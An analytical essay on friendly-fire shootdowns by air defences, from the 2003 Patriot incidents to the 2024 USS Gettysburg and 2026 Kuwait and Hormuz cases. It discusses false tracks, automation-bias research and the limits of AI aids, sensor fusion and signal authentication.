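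According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), Central Command said that one battery detected the aircraft, took it for an Iraqi missile and told the command post, which also designated it a missile. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, detected the aircraft and made the same mistake, concluding that the missile was heading for the battery and the troops it was protecting. The reports made everyone "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile". The command post then ordered the launch of two missiles.

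Hawley's account of the order is more convincing. Riggs had reported the same thing ten months before the official summary came out, writing that an officer told Echo to bring its launchers up and that this set off an automatic launch of two missiles. He and Hawley may have heard it from some of the same people, since both had contacts among the Patriot units based at Fort Bliss in Texas. But their account also explains how a precaution could have led to a launch, and a short official summary could easily have described the order to bring the launchers up as an order to fire.

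Whether the track was false is harder to settle, but several things support Hawley's claim that it was. Riggs had watched missiles appear on the battalion's screens when nothing was there. According to the Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War*, the Army command responsible for Patriot in the war reported that electronic signals had interfered with one another on the crowded battlefield and that this could have contributed to the shootdown of the American fighter. A false track would also explain how an aircraft came to look like a much faster ballistic missile, which Central Command did not explain.

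Other evidence suggests that the crews were tracking real aircraft under the wrong label. Central Command said that both batteries had detected White's jet. The second F/A-18's track changed to a missile on the screen soon afterwards, and Riggs's sources believed that the next day's 15 tracks were also friendly aircraft. Hawley's version also requires an aircraft to have been, by coincidence, close to where the interceptor searched for a missile that did not exist. He has also given an account close to the official version, writing in 2007, and again in Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011), that the F/A-18 was "misclassified as a tactical ballistic missile".

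The earlier wording may only have been shorthand. Hawley had read the secret inquiry reports and had no obvious reason to invent a false track in 2017. The two versions could also overlap, if interference had corrupted the radars' picture of a real aircraft. According to Riggs, none of the battalion's data recorders was working, so there are no recordings that might have settled the question.

In either version, the agreement between the batteries and the command post was much weaker evidence of a real missile than it seemed to the people there. All three made the same mistake at the same time, which suggests that it had a common cause. During the NORAD alarm of 1979, other command centres had satellite and radar information that contradicted the false display. No published account of the F/A-18 shootdown mentions such evidence reaching the Patriot crews before the launch.

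The investigators also disagreed about blame. Hawley says an Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director because there was enough evidence to abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought the board was judging in hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. Central Command decided against disciplinary action. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, but the published summary did not say which ones.

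If Hawley is right, a false track led directly to a launch and a death. No published account suggests that Iraq or anyone else created the track on purpose, and the crews believed it for reasons unrelated to an enemy's skill. The case is good evidence that two crews and a command post can accept a false track as real, but it doesn't show whether an outsider could have made such a track appear at a chosen time and place.

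### Three shortfalls

The Pentagon asked a task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which independently advises the Secretary of Defense, to review Patriot's performance in the war. The full report is secret, but a short summary is public. The task force judged the missile defence "a substantial success". Patriot batteries had engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, with eight confirmed successes and one probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. The task force warned that there was often too little data to determine the exact causes of the friendly-fire incidents, but it identified three shortfalls.

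The first was IFF, the coded system that should have marked coalition aircraft as friendly. It "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and the task force was puzzled that nobody had found the will to fix it. Government Executive quotes a similar complaint from an Army briefing on the lessons of the war, that electronic identification had "too many points of failure". Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, told the magazine that tests had shown the problem as far back as the early 1990s.

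The second was the lack of a shared air picture. The task force found that the radio links and the means of matching tracks between Patriot, AWACS aircraft and Aegis ships were "simply not there", although people tended to assume that these systems shared data and matched their tracks. It also found that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone", a description that fits the battery that shot down the Tornado.

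The F/A-18 shootdown fits this explanation less well, because the two batteries and the command post were in contact. According to Central Command, that contact made them more confident in a mistake. Better links would have helped if they had added a source with correct information, such as a unit that knew where White was flying. More reports from radars with the same fault would only have increased the false confidence. Coyle thought combining data from many different sensors was itself part of the problem.

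The third shortfall was Patriot's largely automatic operation. The task force wrote that crews had learned to trust the software, and that this design would be needed against heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, however, the batteries engaged nine missiles over 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties (individual flights), or more than 4,000 for every missile engaged.

### Why a small error rate was enough

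With so many friendly flights, even a very accurate system's alarms can often be wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that Patriot labels 99% of real missiles and one in 10,000 friendly sorties as hostile. The real rates are not public.

Correct hostile labels: 9 × 0.99 = 8.9

Wrong hostile labels: 41,000 × 1/10,000 = 4.1

Share of hostile labels that are wrong: 4.1 ÷ (8.9 + 4.1) = 0.32

Nearly a third of the tracks labelled hostile would be friendly aircraft, even though the system identified 99.99% of friendly flights correctly. Improving its ability to recognise missiles would hardly help, because the share would still be 31% if it caught all nine. To bring the share down to 5%, the system could misidentify only one in about 87,000 friendly sorties.

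A much smaller share of hostile labels would be wrong in a bigger attack. With 900 missiles and the same number of friendly flights, there would be 891 correct labels and still only 4.1 wrong ones, so a crew that fired at every hostile label would be wrong less than once in 200 times. The engineers who first wrote Patriot's automatic logic had planned for that sort of war, but trusting the labels in the same way was dangerous over Iraq.

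In the 2003 war, American Patriot units fired on 11 occasions, nine times at missiles and twice at friendly aircraft. Friendly aircraft were therefore the target in 18% of firings, a figure Hawley calls unacceptable. The risk to a pilot on any one flight was much lower, about one in 20,000, because the two losses occurred over 41,000 sorties.

The 18% is based on launches and the illustrative figure on labels, so the two can't be compared directly. Crews such as Alpha's saw a hostile label and held their fire. Riggs wrote of hundreds of false missile tracks, so the labels on the screens may have been wrong far more often than the launches were. A single flight could also pass several batteries, each with many chances to mislabel it, and the task force put the possible observations of friendly aircraft in the millions. Spurious tracks would add wrong labels unconnected to any of the 41,000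 sorties. If Hawley is right, the track that led to White's death was spurious.

The Arms Control Association notes that Iraq fired at least 23 ballistic and cruise missiles and that Patriots engaged only nine. Some of the others were out of range or seemed to threaten nothing, but the Army did not account for all of them. The Patriots' record of nine successes in nine engagements is therefore little evidence of how many missiles a more cautious system would have let through.

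### What the Army changed

The Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, made the first change after the F/A-18 was lost. It forbade the units to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. A ballistic missile usually arrives too soon for a battery to ask permission, so in Hawley's view the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that needed intercepting, so it never became clear how much harm the rule could have done.

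The Army then replaced the standby measure, which Hawley calls "not a good solution" in the *Armed Forces Journal* article. He describes its successor, a control called Weapon Safe, which prevents the system from engaging a track until an operator explicitly consents. Operators now decide directly whether to fire, without having to remember what else a launcher command will do.

Other changes dealt with the shortfalls that the Defense Science Board had found. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) lists satellite radio links between battalion command posts and higher headquarters, software better at classifying objects and matching tracks, and new procedures. The commander who reviewed the RAF inquiry recommended that every aircraft have its IFF checked after take-off and that the Tornado's cockpit warning cover every kind of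 IFF failure. Britain's Ministry of Defence said in 2004 that it was carrying out the recommendations.

The task force also advised that Patriot move to "more of a 'man-in-the-loop' philosophy" and that crews train on confusing scenarios with surprises they had not been briefed on, as Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) report in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*. They argue that people control a weapon only if they consciously decide to shoot rather than go along with the computer's recommendation. By that standard, a consent button does not guarantee control, since the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a decision to make and still followed the computer's recommendation.

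A test in 2006 suggested how difficult the change would be. The Army tried new software meant to correct the faults of 2003 and a larger battalion command post team modelled on the combat information centre of an Aegis cruiser. Hawley, whose group helped evaluate the test, reports that the unit completed its training events without reaching the required standard. Friendly-fire incidents like those in Iraq were still "all-too-frequent" during the test. The request to release the software nevertheless said that all was well with the system and said little about the human problems.

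Hawley was not neutral, since he had warned the Army in 1992 and his team later designed some of the training he wanted it to adopt. But others reached similar conclusions. The Army's own board of inquiry had written that Patriot was "too lethal" a weapon for crews with so little training. Years later, the Pentagon's head of operational testing said a newer version demanded more expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

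By 2017, Hawley thought the most important improvement was the Army's acceptance that Patriot is not always right. Instructors taught crews to question the computer's classification of a track and used incidents like those of 2003 in training. The Army had also increased oversight of decisions to fire. But it had not made training much longer, and it had added most of the new material to old courses. Units had bought extra training equipment without adopting the teaching methods that Hawley's team considered more important.

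The Army also still moved soldiers to other jobs before they became truly proficient. After the war, the command responsible for Patriot had recommended that the Army consider putting more senior officers in charge of batteries. In 2025 a Patriot crew defending Al Udeid air base in Qatar against Iranian missiles still had a "young lieutenant" at the controls, with about two minutes to succeed or fail, according to General Dan Caine, quoted in The War Zone's *Largest Patriot Salvo In U.S. Military History Launched*.

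Hawley's most serious complaint was that when tests departed from the script, crews facing situations they had not seen or trained for still made the kind of mistakes that had killed the three airmen in 2003.

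## Whether operators and AI aids catch a false track

Armed forces often respond to concerns about false tracks by saying that a person makes the final decision, and that person does sometimes catch the mistake. In April 2003, two Patriot batteries held their fire when their computers wrongly showed incoming missiles, and in 1979, officers began within a minute to doubt the attack shown on NORAD's displays. But on the night of the F/A-18 shootdown, two Patriot batteries and a command post all accepted the same error. Researchers have tried to work out when people correct a machine and when they go along with it.

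### Why people go along with a machine

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes two kinds of mistake that automation bias can cause. In an error of commission, someone follows a machine's wrong advice, as the soldiers who shot down the Tornado did. In an error of omission, someone fails to act because the machine gave no alert. People can also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice because it comes from a machine, which researchers call algorithm aversion.

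Automation bias is hard to train out of people because deferring to an accurate machine is usually sensible. Suppose a computer labels 1,000 tracks and gets 990 right, while an operator judging independently would get 900 right.

Errors if the operator always accepts the computer's label: 10

Errors if the operator always follows their own judgement: 1,000 × 0.1 = 100

The independent operator catches nine of the computer's ten errors but wrongly overrules 99 correct labels, some of which could belong to real missiles. The operator who defers catches none of the computer's errors but makes far fewer mistakes overall. An ideal operator would overrule the computer only on strong evidence that the computer lacked, but in a Patriot control station, most of what the operator knows about a track comes through that computer.

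Long watches add to the problem because people monitor both an automated system and their task less closely as they come to trust the system. The CSET paper quotes Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, who tested the company's Autopilot in 2016 and wrote that he got so comfortable that he missed motorway exits while busy with emails and calls. Automation has made flying much safer, but it also gives airline pilots less practice at taking over in difficult conditions, which may make them less able to do so when they must. An air-defence operator may likewise go weeks without having to correct the system, then have a minute to recognise a false track for the first time.

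People can fail to catch a system's errors even without time pressure. Britain's Post Office wrongly prosecuted 736 sub-postmasters because of a faulty accounting system, and the people who trusted its figures had years to question them.

A more accurate computer can make the remaining errors harder to catch. Lyell and Coiera (2016) reported in a review that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. Fewer mistakes may still get through. For example, if a computer's errors fall from 100 to 10 and operators catch a tenth of them instead of half, the number they miss drops from 50 to 9, though they would have little reason to expect those nine.

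### Friend or foe in ten seconds

Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran the largest experiment on this question in a military setting, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan.

Each participant looked at pictures of aircraft and used three features of the wings and tail to decide whether each aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more with a limit of ten or seven seconds and with parts of the aircraft obscured. In most of these rounds, they then received a suggestion and could change their answer. The suggestion came from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm described as either extensively tested or still undergoing testing, and it was randomly right or wrong.

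People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly more inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn compare the pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. If soldiers behave the same way, a short introductory course on AI could make them more likely to defer to it than no course would. But the experiment compared different people at one time and did not follow anyone through training.

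Future officers did better in a later study. In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's academy, and compared them with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026).

| | Cadets | Young public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
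| Changed their answer after advice, overall | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| After advice from an AI | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| After advice from a human | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| When the adviser was "extensively tested" | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| When the adviser was "still undergoing testing" | 4.6% | 11.4% |

The paper's summary statistics give higher overall rates of 14% and 23%, but the ratio between the groups is similar. Changing an answer can be correct, so Kahn and colleagues also looked at the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against the picture. They counted accepting wrong advice as automation bias and rejecting correct advice as algorithm aversion. They conclude that the cadets' trust in the AI was better calibrated than the public's, and suggest that military education may partly explain this.

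Skill at the task may be a simpler explanation for some of the difference. The young public scored 52% in the practice round, where guessing between the two possible answers would give 50%. People who are guessing have little reason to stand by their first answer. The cadets could often identify the aircraft themselves, which may be why they changed their answers less. The raw rates cannot separate the effect of skill from that of attitudes to AI. The public also took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets, when fewer people had used AI tools.

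Kahn and colleagues consider the cadets' greater trust in well-tested advisers reasonable, because such advisers deserve more trust. In this experiment, however, the description of testing was unrelated to whether the advice was right. The cadets could not have known that, and in service a good testing record is usually a sign of reliability. But a well-tested system would keep its good reputation even while it was processing false data.

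The task was also easier than an air-defence crew's in that participants saw a picture and made up their own minds before they received any advice. A Patriot crew may see the computer's label first and never see the aircraft. The survey took the cadets a median of 12 minutes, so it could not test the effects of a long watch. Every picture showed an aircraft, so the experiments tested misidentification, and participants never had to decide whether a track had any object behind it.

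### Patriot crews and Aegis crews

An organisation can encourage or discourage automation bias. In a CSET report, Kahn and colleagues compared the U.S. Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis, two systems with very similar automatic functions, from identifying tracks to firing.

Army guidance in 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default mode. The Army's training relied on repetitive drills, and Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War gave crews little reason to doubt the system. CSET's paper calls the result "a bias towards the system", much as Hawley had. It quotes a researcher who concluded that with poorly trained staff, a semi-automatic system is "de facto a fully automated system".

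The Navy relied more on people. Several qualified officers and sailors help identify a track on an Aegis ship, and they can do this manually even when automatic functions are on. A 1991 Navy training manual warned that the IFF equipment might be faulty. CSET describes this approach as a bias towards the human, and treats USS Vincennes as an example of how it can fail.

The comparison is useful for showing that people using similar equipment can develop very different habits, but it explains the accidents less well. The 1991 manual came out three years after the Vincennes shot down Flight 655, so it cannot show how that crew had learned to work. The paper also wrongly says that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian. The track carried a hostile label, so the crew ignored good data but did not overrule a computer identification of the aircraft as an airliner.

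Neither trusting the computer nor relying on people looks like a dependable safeguard. Crews taught to trust the screen will miss the computer's errors, and people pass errors to one another.

### Mistakes made before the crew arrives

Some causes of an accident may arise years before an operator uses the system. In *Machine Failing*, Ding argues that research on military accidents has given too little attention to how armed forces buy and develop software.

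Ding contrasts his argument with two older theories. According to normal accidents theory, accidents are unavoidable in very complex systems where one fault quickly leads to another. Research on high-reliability organisations offers a more optimistic view, that a good safety culture and respect for experienced operators can prevent most accidents. Ding objects that both theories consider a system only once it is in service, after contractors have decided what the screens show and what the operator has to remember.

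The U.S. military has often bought software in a fixed sequence, in which officials set the requirements, a contractor writes the program, and operators try it near the end. If they find a display confusing at that point, it is too late to change the basic design. Ding thinks accidents are less likely when operators test early versions and developers keep revising them.

His example is a real missile that was missed, not a false track. In February 1991 an Iraqi Scud hit an American barracks at Dhahran and killed 28 soldiers after a Patriot battery failed to intercept it. A timing error in the software grew worse the longer the computer ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but did not treat it as urgent because they doubted that crews would run the system for so long without restarting it. They would have known that crews did so if they had better understood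 how soldiers used Patriot.

Ding applies the theory to the Vincennes, the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and the collision of the destroyer USS John McCain with a tanker in 2017, which killed ten sailors. He argues that in his fourth case, the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, software developed in close contact with its users reduced the risks.

The theory fits much of what investigators found in the air-defence cases. The large screen in front of the Vincennes's captain could not show an aircraft's changing height, and Patriot's programmers had defined an anti-radiation missile so broadly that a Tornado matched the definition. But one success and three failures cannot show how many accidents a different way of buying software would prevent. Critics of the crews could reply that other people used the same equipment without shooting down a friendly aircraft. Ding accepts that human error played a part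 but argues that the design made such errors more likely. A recent accident at sea gives that argument some further support.

### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at American F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. One missile destroyed a jet just after its two crew members ejected. The crew of a second jet later told investigators that the other missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The cruiser also targeted a third aircraft but did not fire at it.

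The crew of the cruiser Gettysburg thought the jets were anti-ship cruise missiles. The Truman's aircraft had attacked Houthi targets in Yemen hours earlier, and the Houthis had responded with drones and cruise missiles sooner than the crew expected. Some of the Truman's strike aircraft had to switch to defending the ships, which surprised the Gettysburg's captain. By the time the jets returned to the carrier, people aboard the cruiser believed all friendly aircraft had already landed.

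The ship's IFF had been failing intermittently for weeks, and the crew on duty did not know it was not working. Air Force Times (2025), citing the Navy's investigation, reports that Link 16, the radio network through which ships and aircraft share tracks, had been down for about three hours that evening. According to The Washington Times (2025), a new shift had taken over while the jets were returning and saw them on the screens as unknown contacts.

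The investigators blamed "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working. This resembles an error of omission. The crew relied on the equipment to mark friendly aircraft, and when it did not, they took the missing label to mean that the aircraft were not friendly. The fault was dangerous because it was hidden, since a crew who knew that the IFF was broken would have had a reason to look for other evidence.

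Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) quotes the investigation's finding that people on watch across the carrier's group "possessed sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident". The group's staff first saw a sign of trouble when its lawyer noticed friendly symbols on what others had identified as a cruise missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The officer in charge of the staff's watch did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes. The cruiser had fired both missiles within about a minute, but the investigators thought the admiral commanding the group should have stopped the second shot.

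The Navy relieved the captain of the cruiser Gettysburg in January 2025, and investigators judged the decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) gives the official causes as too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser (people did not speak up firmly enough), and poor cohesion across the group. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the 45 days before the incident with the other ships.

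That summary does not mention equipment, but a naval officer who briefed reporters said the IFF problem existed "across the board", not only on cruisers. Another said the Navy had spent over $55 million since the shootdown on correcting faults in Aegis. TWZ also reports 15 new training initiatives. The captain could have asked more questions, but the software had put other crews at similar risk. Ding thinks investigators leave out this kind of cause when they concentrate on the people who fired.

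The Gettysburg case also weakens the contrast between the Navy's reliance on people and the Army's reliance on machines. The ship had many trained people involved in identification, as the Navy intends, but some of them were waiting for a machine to identify friendly aircraft.

### Kuwait and the Strait of Hormuz, 2026

Two further cases come from the American war with Iran that began at the end of February 2026. On the morning of 2 March, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighter-bombers over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected safely. U.S. Central Command said in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that "Kuwaiti air defenses" had shot the jets down by mistake during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones, but it gave no cause.

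Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cited unnamed sources who said that at least one Kuwaiti fighter was responsible. The Wall Street Journal's sources said that a single F/A-18 had fired three missiles while Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace, according to TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (2026). The phrase "air defenses" suggests missiles fired from the ground, and New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) reported on 5 March, after the Air & Space Forces Magazine article, that the general consensus blamed a Patriot operated by Kuwait.

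The evidence that a fighter shot the jets down is better. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (2026) describes a video, filmed from a street, of jets fighting in a clear sky. Air Data News says the damage to one F-15E is consistent with a missile from behind, but notes that neither government has confirmed which weapon was involved.

Later official information has added little. In September, Valduga (2026) reported in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* that the Congressional Research Service, which advises the U.S. Congress, had listed all three jets as lost to friendly fire. The listing confirms how the jets were lost but does not explain why anyone fired.

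If a Kuwaiti pilot shot down the F-15Es, the case is weak evidence about Patriot or its crews. It would show that a pilot could misidentify friendly aircraft three times in daylight, although it is not public whether the pilot could see them clearly or was relying on radar. *New Lines* linked the shootdown to the dangers of AI, but its article contains no evidence that AI was involved.

On 4 December 2026 an American F-16 crashed near the coast of Oman, by the Strait of Hormuz, after its pilot ejected. Iran's Revolutionary Guards had just launched drones and missiles towards merchant ships and American forces. In a preliminary assessment, Central Command attributed the loss to "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (quoted in Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). The statement came two days after the loss and was the first public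 American explanation, according to Pitas and Lang (2026), *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*.

Slayton writes that it is unclear whether anything hit the F-16 before it went down. An unnamed American official confirmed that American forces had fired on it (Toropin, 2026, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*). The same day, the Pentagon announced that it would replace the term "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting". The new term could describe a pilot who chose the wrong target, a false track, or a correct track with the wrong identity, so it does not indicate what went wrong.

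No official source has attributed any of these three incidents to spoofed data. This is fairly good evidence that there was none in the Gettysburg case, because a long investigation explained the incident by broken equipment and human mistakes, although the Navy removed parts of the public version. It is much weaker evidence for Kuwait and Hormuz, where the authorities have published almost nothing about the causes. In all three cases the targets were real aircraft, and the shooting happened during or after a real attack. People on the same side could not reliably recognise one another, despite years of shared procedures.

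### What AI aids could change

In the war with Iran, Central Command reportedly made extensive use of the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources and uses AI to pick out possible targets. According to *What is Human in Judgment?*, Maven gave senior commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days. Before the war, an Army unit using Maven had matched the performance of a targeting centre from the 2003 invasion of Iraq with 20 people, compared with more than 2,000 at the centre.

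Those systems mostly help find targets. Air defences already work in seconds, so AI would have to offer something other than speed. One possibility is a learned classifier, a program that learns from examples how to tell a missile from an airliner instead of following rules an engineer wrote. Another is fusion, in which a computer combines reports from many sensors into one picture.

A fused picture can spread one bad input to everyone who uses it and make that input look better supported than it is. Suppose the odds that an unfamiliar track is a real missile start at 1 to 100, and that each sensor report is ten times as likely if the missile is real as if it is not.

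After one report: odds of 10 to 100, or a 9% chance that it is real

After three independent reports: odds of 1,000 to 100, or a 91% chance

If the second and third reports only repeat the first, the correct probability is still 9%. A program that treated them as independent would show 91%, and a crew would see three sources in agreement. People make the same mistake, as the Patriot crews did in 2003. A widely shared AI picture could spread the mistake across a whole force.

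In *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management*, a student engineering report from the Naval Postgraduate School, Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues (2021) warn that AI aids for air and missile defence might be trained on faulty, old or meaningless data, that two aids might disagree, and that crews might distrust a good aid and ignore it. One of their scenarios describes how bad training data could lead a ship to attack something that was not hostile. They did not measure how common these hazards would be.

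Real missile attacks are rare and known false tracks are rarer still, so a classifier may have few examples of either to learn from. Its mistakes may also be hard to spot. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin note that AI errors are often plausible but false answers rather than obvious failures. A tired operator is least likely to question errors of this kind.

Computers, however, can compare more records than any crew could read. Bergman found the false warships by searching a global database for a pattern that was invisible on the map, and the Georgia Tech team's program picked out impossible movements among hundreds of thousands of ships. Neither method depended on anyone noticing a strange track on a screen. But both had advantages that an air-defence crew would lack, including months of data and time to check the results.

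An aid of this sort might have helped the Gettysburg. Investigators found "multiple data points" showing that the jets were friendly, and a computer could have combined them while the crew was busy. But it would have needed information from the same equipment that was failing. A much simpler alarm to alert the new shift that the IFF was not working might have helped as much, without AI.

AI could also give an enemy something new to deceive. Much academic research shows that people can fool image classifiers. However, *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 RAND report by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, found that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the U.S. military than that research implies. Such attacks take a lot of knowledge and are hard to carry out in the field, and an enemy often has cheaper and more effective ways to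 hide something. Combining different types of sensor reduces the risk further.

The finding is reassuring about AI systems that search for hidden equipment, which RAND studied, but it does not show that a defence would avoid being fooled by objects that are not there. Zhang and colleagues considered that an enemy might use decoys to make an AI system report such objects, but left the question for later work. They expected the main harm to be wasted effort, because people would have to review the false reports. Their scenario allowed time for that review. An air-defence crew might have only seconds, and a mistake could mean firing a missile at a friendly aircraft.

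None of these studies tested whether an AI aid makes crews better or worse at recognising a false air track. According to a review of research on other automated aids by Romeo and Conti (2025), which Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite, the most effective designs encourage people to question the output and check it independently. Explanations that are too simple, or that take too much effort to follow, can increase misplaced trust. Operators could check a track more easily if the aid showed which sensors supported it and which should have detected it but had not, whereas a display of only "hostile, 91%" would mostly encourage them to agree.

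## Technical checks on whether a track is real

An operator who doubts a track needs evidence from a source other than the equipment that produced it, such as a second kind of sensor. Other proposals aim to keep bad data out or make it easier to notice. They include navigation and IFF signals that a receiver can authenticate, labels that record each report's source, a barrier between exercise and live data, and alarms for data that contradicts itself. These checks address different errors, and several are far from everyday use.

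### A second kind of sensor

A second sensor checks whether anything is there, and works best if it measures something different from the first. A radar detects an echo, a warning satellite detects the heat of a missile's motor, and a lookout sees light, so a fault in one should not produce the same false object in the others. A second sensor helps much less against misidentification, because two radars can give the same position for an airliner without showing what it is.

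Agreement between sensors is stronger evidence that a track is real when the sensors are unlikely to go wrong together. If each of two sensors shows a false object once in 1,000 cases, and their errors are unconnected, both will show one in the same case only once in a million.

Both wrong by coincidence: 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 1,000,000

Now suppose that a single cause, such as a fault in a computer that handles data from both, also makes both wrong at once in 1 of every 10,000 cases.

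Both wrong for either reason: 1/10,000 + 1/1,000,000 = 101 in 1,000,000

The two sensors are now about 100 times more likely to be wrong together. Better sensors would hardly help. If each made an independent error in only one of 10,000 cases, both would err by coincidence once in 100 million cases, but the common cause would still mislead both about 100 times in a million. A third sensor would help only if the common cause did not affect it.

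Agreement among Patriot units in 2003 was weak evidence that a track was real because the units used the same kind of equipment. The satellites and radars that contradicted NORAD's display in 1979 were useful because their data did not depend on the faulty computer. Satellite images exposed the false warship tracks because the images did not rely on AIS.

A second source might have settled some of the other cases. At Dhahran in 1991, the lack of any satellite detection might have shown that the track was false, if the crew had time to consider it. The correct identification made aboard the Sides would have helped the crew of the Vincennes more than another radar. Off Kiska, the crews could check by eye, but they fired even though they saw no target.

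A second source can also be missing when a crew needs it. On one night in December 2024, the cruiser Gettysburg had trouble with IFF and Link 16, and TWZ reports that the E-2D Hawkeye radar aircraft overhead also had radar problems. Any of the three might have helped the crew correct its mistake, and the faults may have been unconnected.

Asking other people does not always work either, because a reply of "not ours" is good evidence only if whoever gives it would know. In February 2024 the German frigate Hessen, newly arrived in the Red Sea to protect shipping, detected an unknown drone. *Allies probe accidental targeting of US drone by German navy frigate* (Navy Times, 2024) reports that the crew asked nearby allies about it, then fired two missiles, which both missed. The drone was an American MQ-9 flying with its transponder off, and the people the crew asked did not know whose it was.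 Bruxelles2 (2024), citing a German official, adds that allied operations centres had no information about the flight, and that the captain ordered the shot because 15 merchant ships were in the area.

Requiring two sensors to agree would also let more real attacks through. If each sensor detects 95 of every 100 real missiles and their misses are independent, both sensors would detect only about 90 of every 100 on average.

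Both detect the missile: 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.90

A crew who fired only when both sensors agreed would ignore about ten missiles in 100, twice as many as with one sensor. They can avoid some of these misses by weighing the second sensor's readings as evidence instead of requiring both sensors to agree, but then they have to judge how much weight to give a lack of detection. The satellites' failure to detect any missiles was strong evidence against an attack by more than 200 missiles, but a lack of detection is weak evidence if the sensor is broken or pointed elsewhere.

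Armed forces have used different kinds of sensor for decades. American missile warning combined satellites and radars in the 1970s, and carrier groups fly radar aircraft such as the Hawkeye. Getting the sensors' information to the crew who must decide whether to fire has been harder, and the Defense Science Board found this lacking in 2003. Armed forces publish little about when a crew must have a second source before firing, or about the cost of the radio links that carry the data.

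### Authenticated satellite navigation

Authentication lets a receiver check that a navigation signal comes from a real satellite, which protects ships and aircraft from being misled by spoofing. An air-defence crew cannot use it to tell whether a radar track is real, but it could help them indirectly. Fewer friendly or civilian craft would stray into defended areas, and units that know their own positions accurately can match one another's tracks more easily.

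After trials, the European Union declared OSNMA, a civilian authentication service on its Galileo satellites, operational on 24 July 2025. It adds a digital signature to the navigation message, which a compatible receiver uses to check that the data came from Galileo and that nobody has altered it. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026) reports that every newly registered truck and bus in the EU has needed a device with this function since December 2025, and that Romania is among the first countries to require authenticated positions on new patrol vessels. The signal is free, according to GPS World's *Galileo OSNMA authentication service now operational*, and users do not have to store secret keys, so most of the remaining cost is a suitable receiver.

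OSNMA helps a receiver recognise data that it cannot authenticate, but it does not prevent spoofing or protect against jamming, according to the European GNSS Service Centre. The Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway* reports that Galileo's engineers are still qualifying a second service, which will authenticate the signal that receivers use to measure their distance from a satellite.

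Civilian GPS is further behind. NTS-3, an American experimental satellite, is meant to test CHIMERA, a method for authenticating both the orbit data and the distance measurement, according to the U.S. Air Force's research laboratory (AFRL, 2019). It was in orbit by August 2025 after several delays. Its predecessor had flown in 1977, and the RNT Foundation (2025), which campaigns for backups to GPS, called one contractor's celebration of the first such effort in almost 50 years "bitter-sweet".

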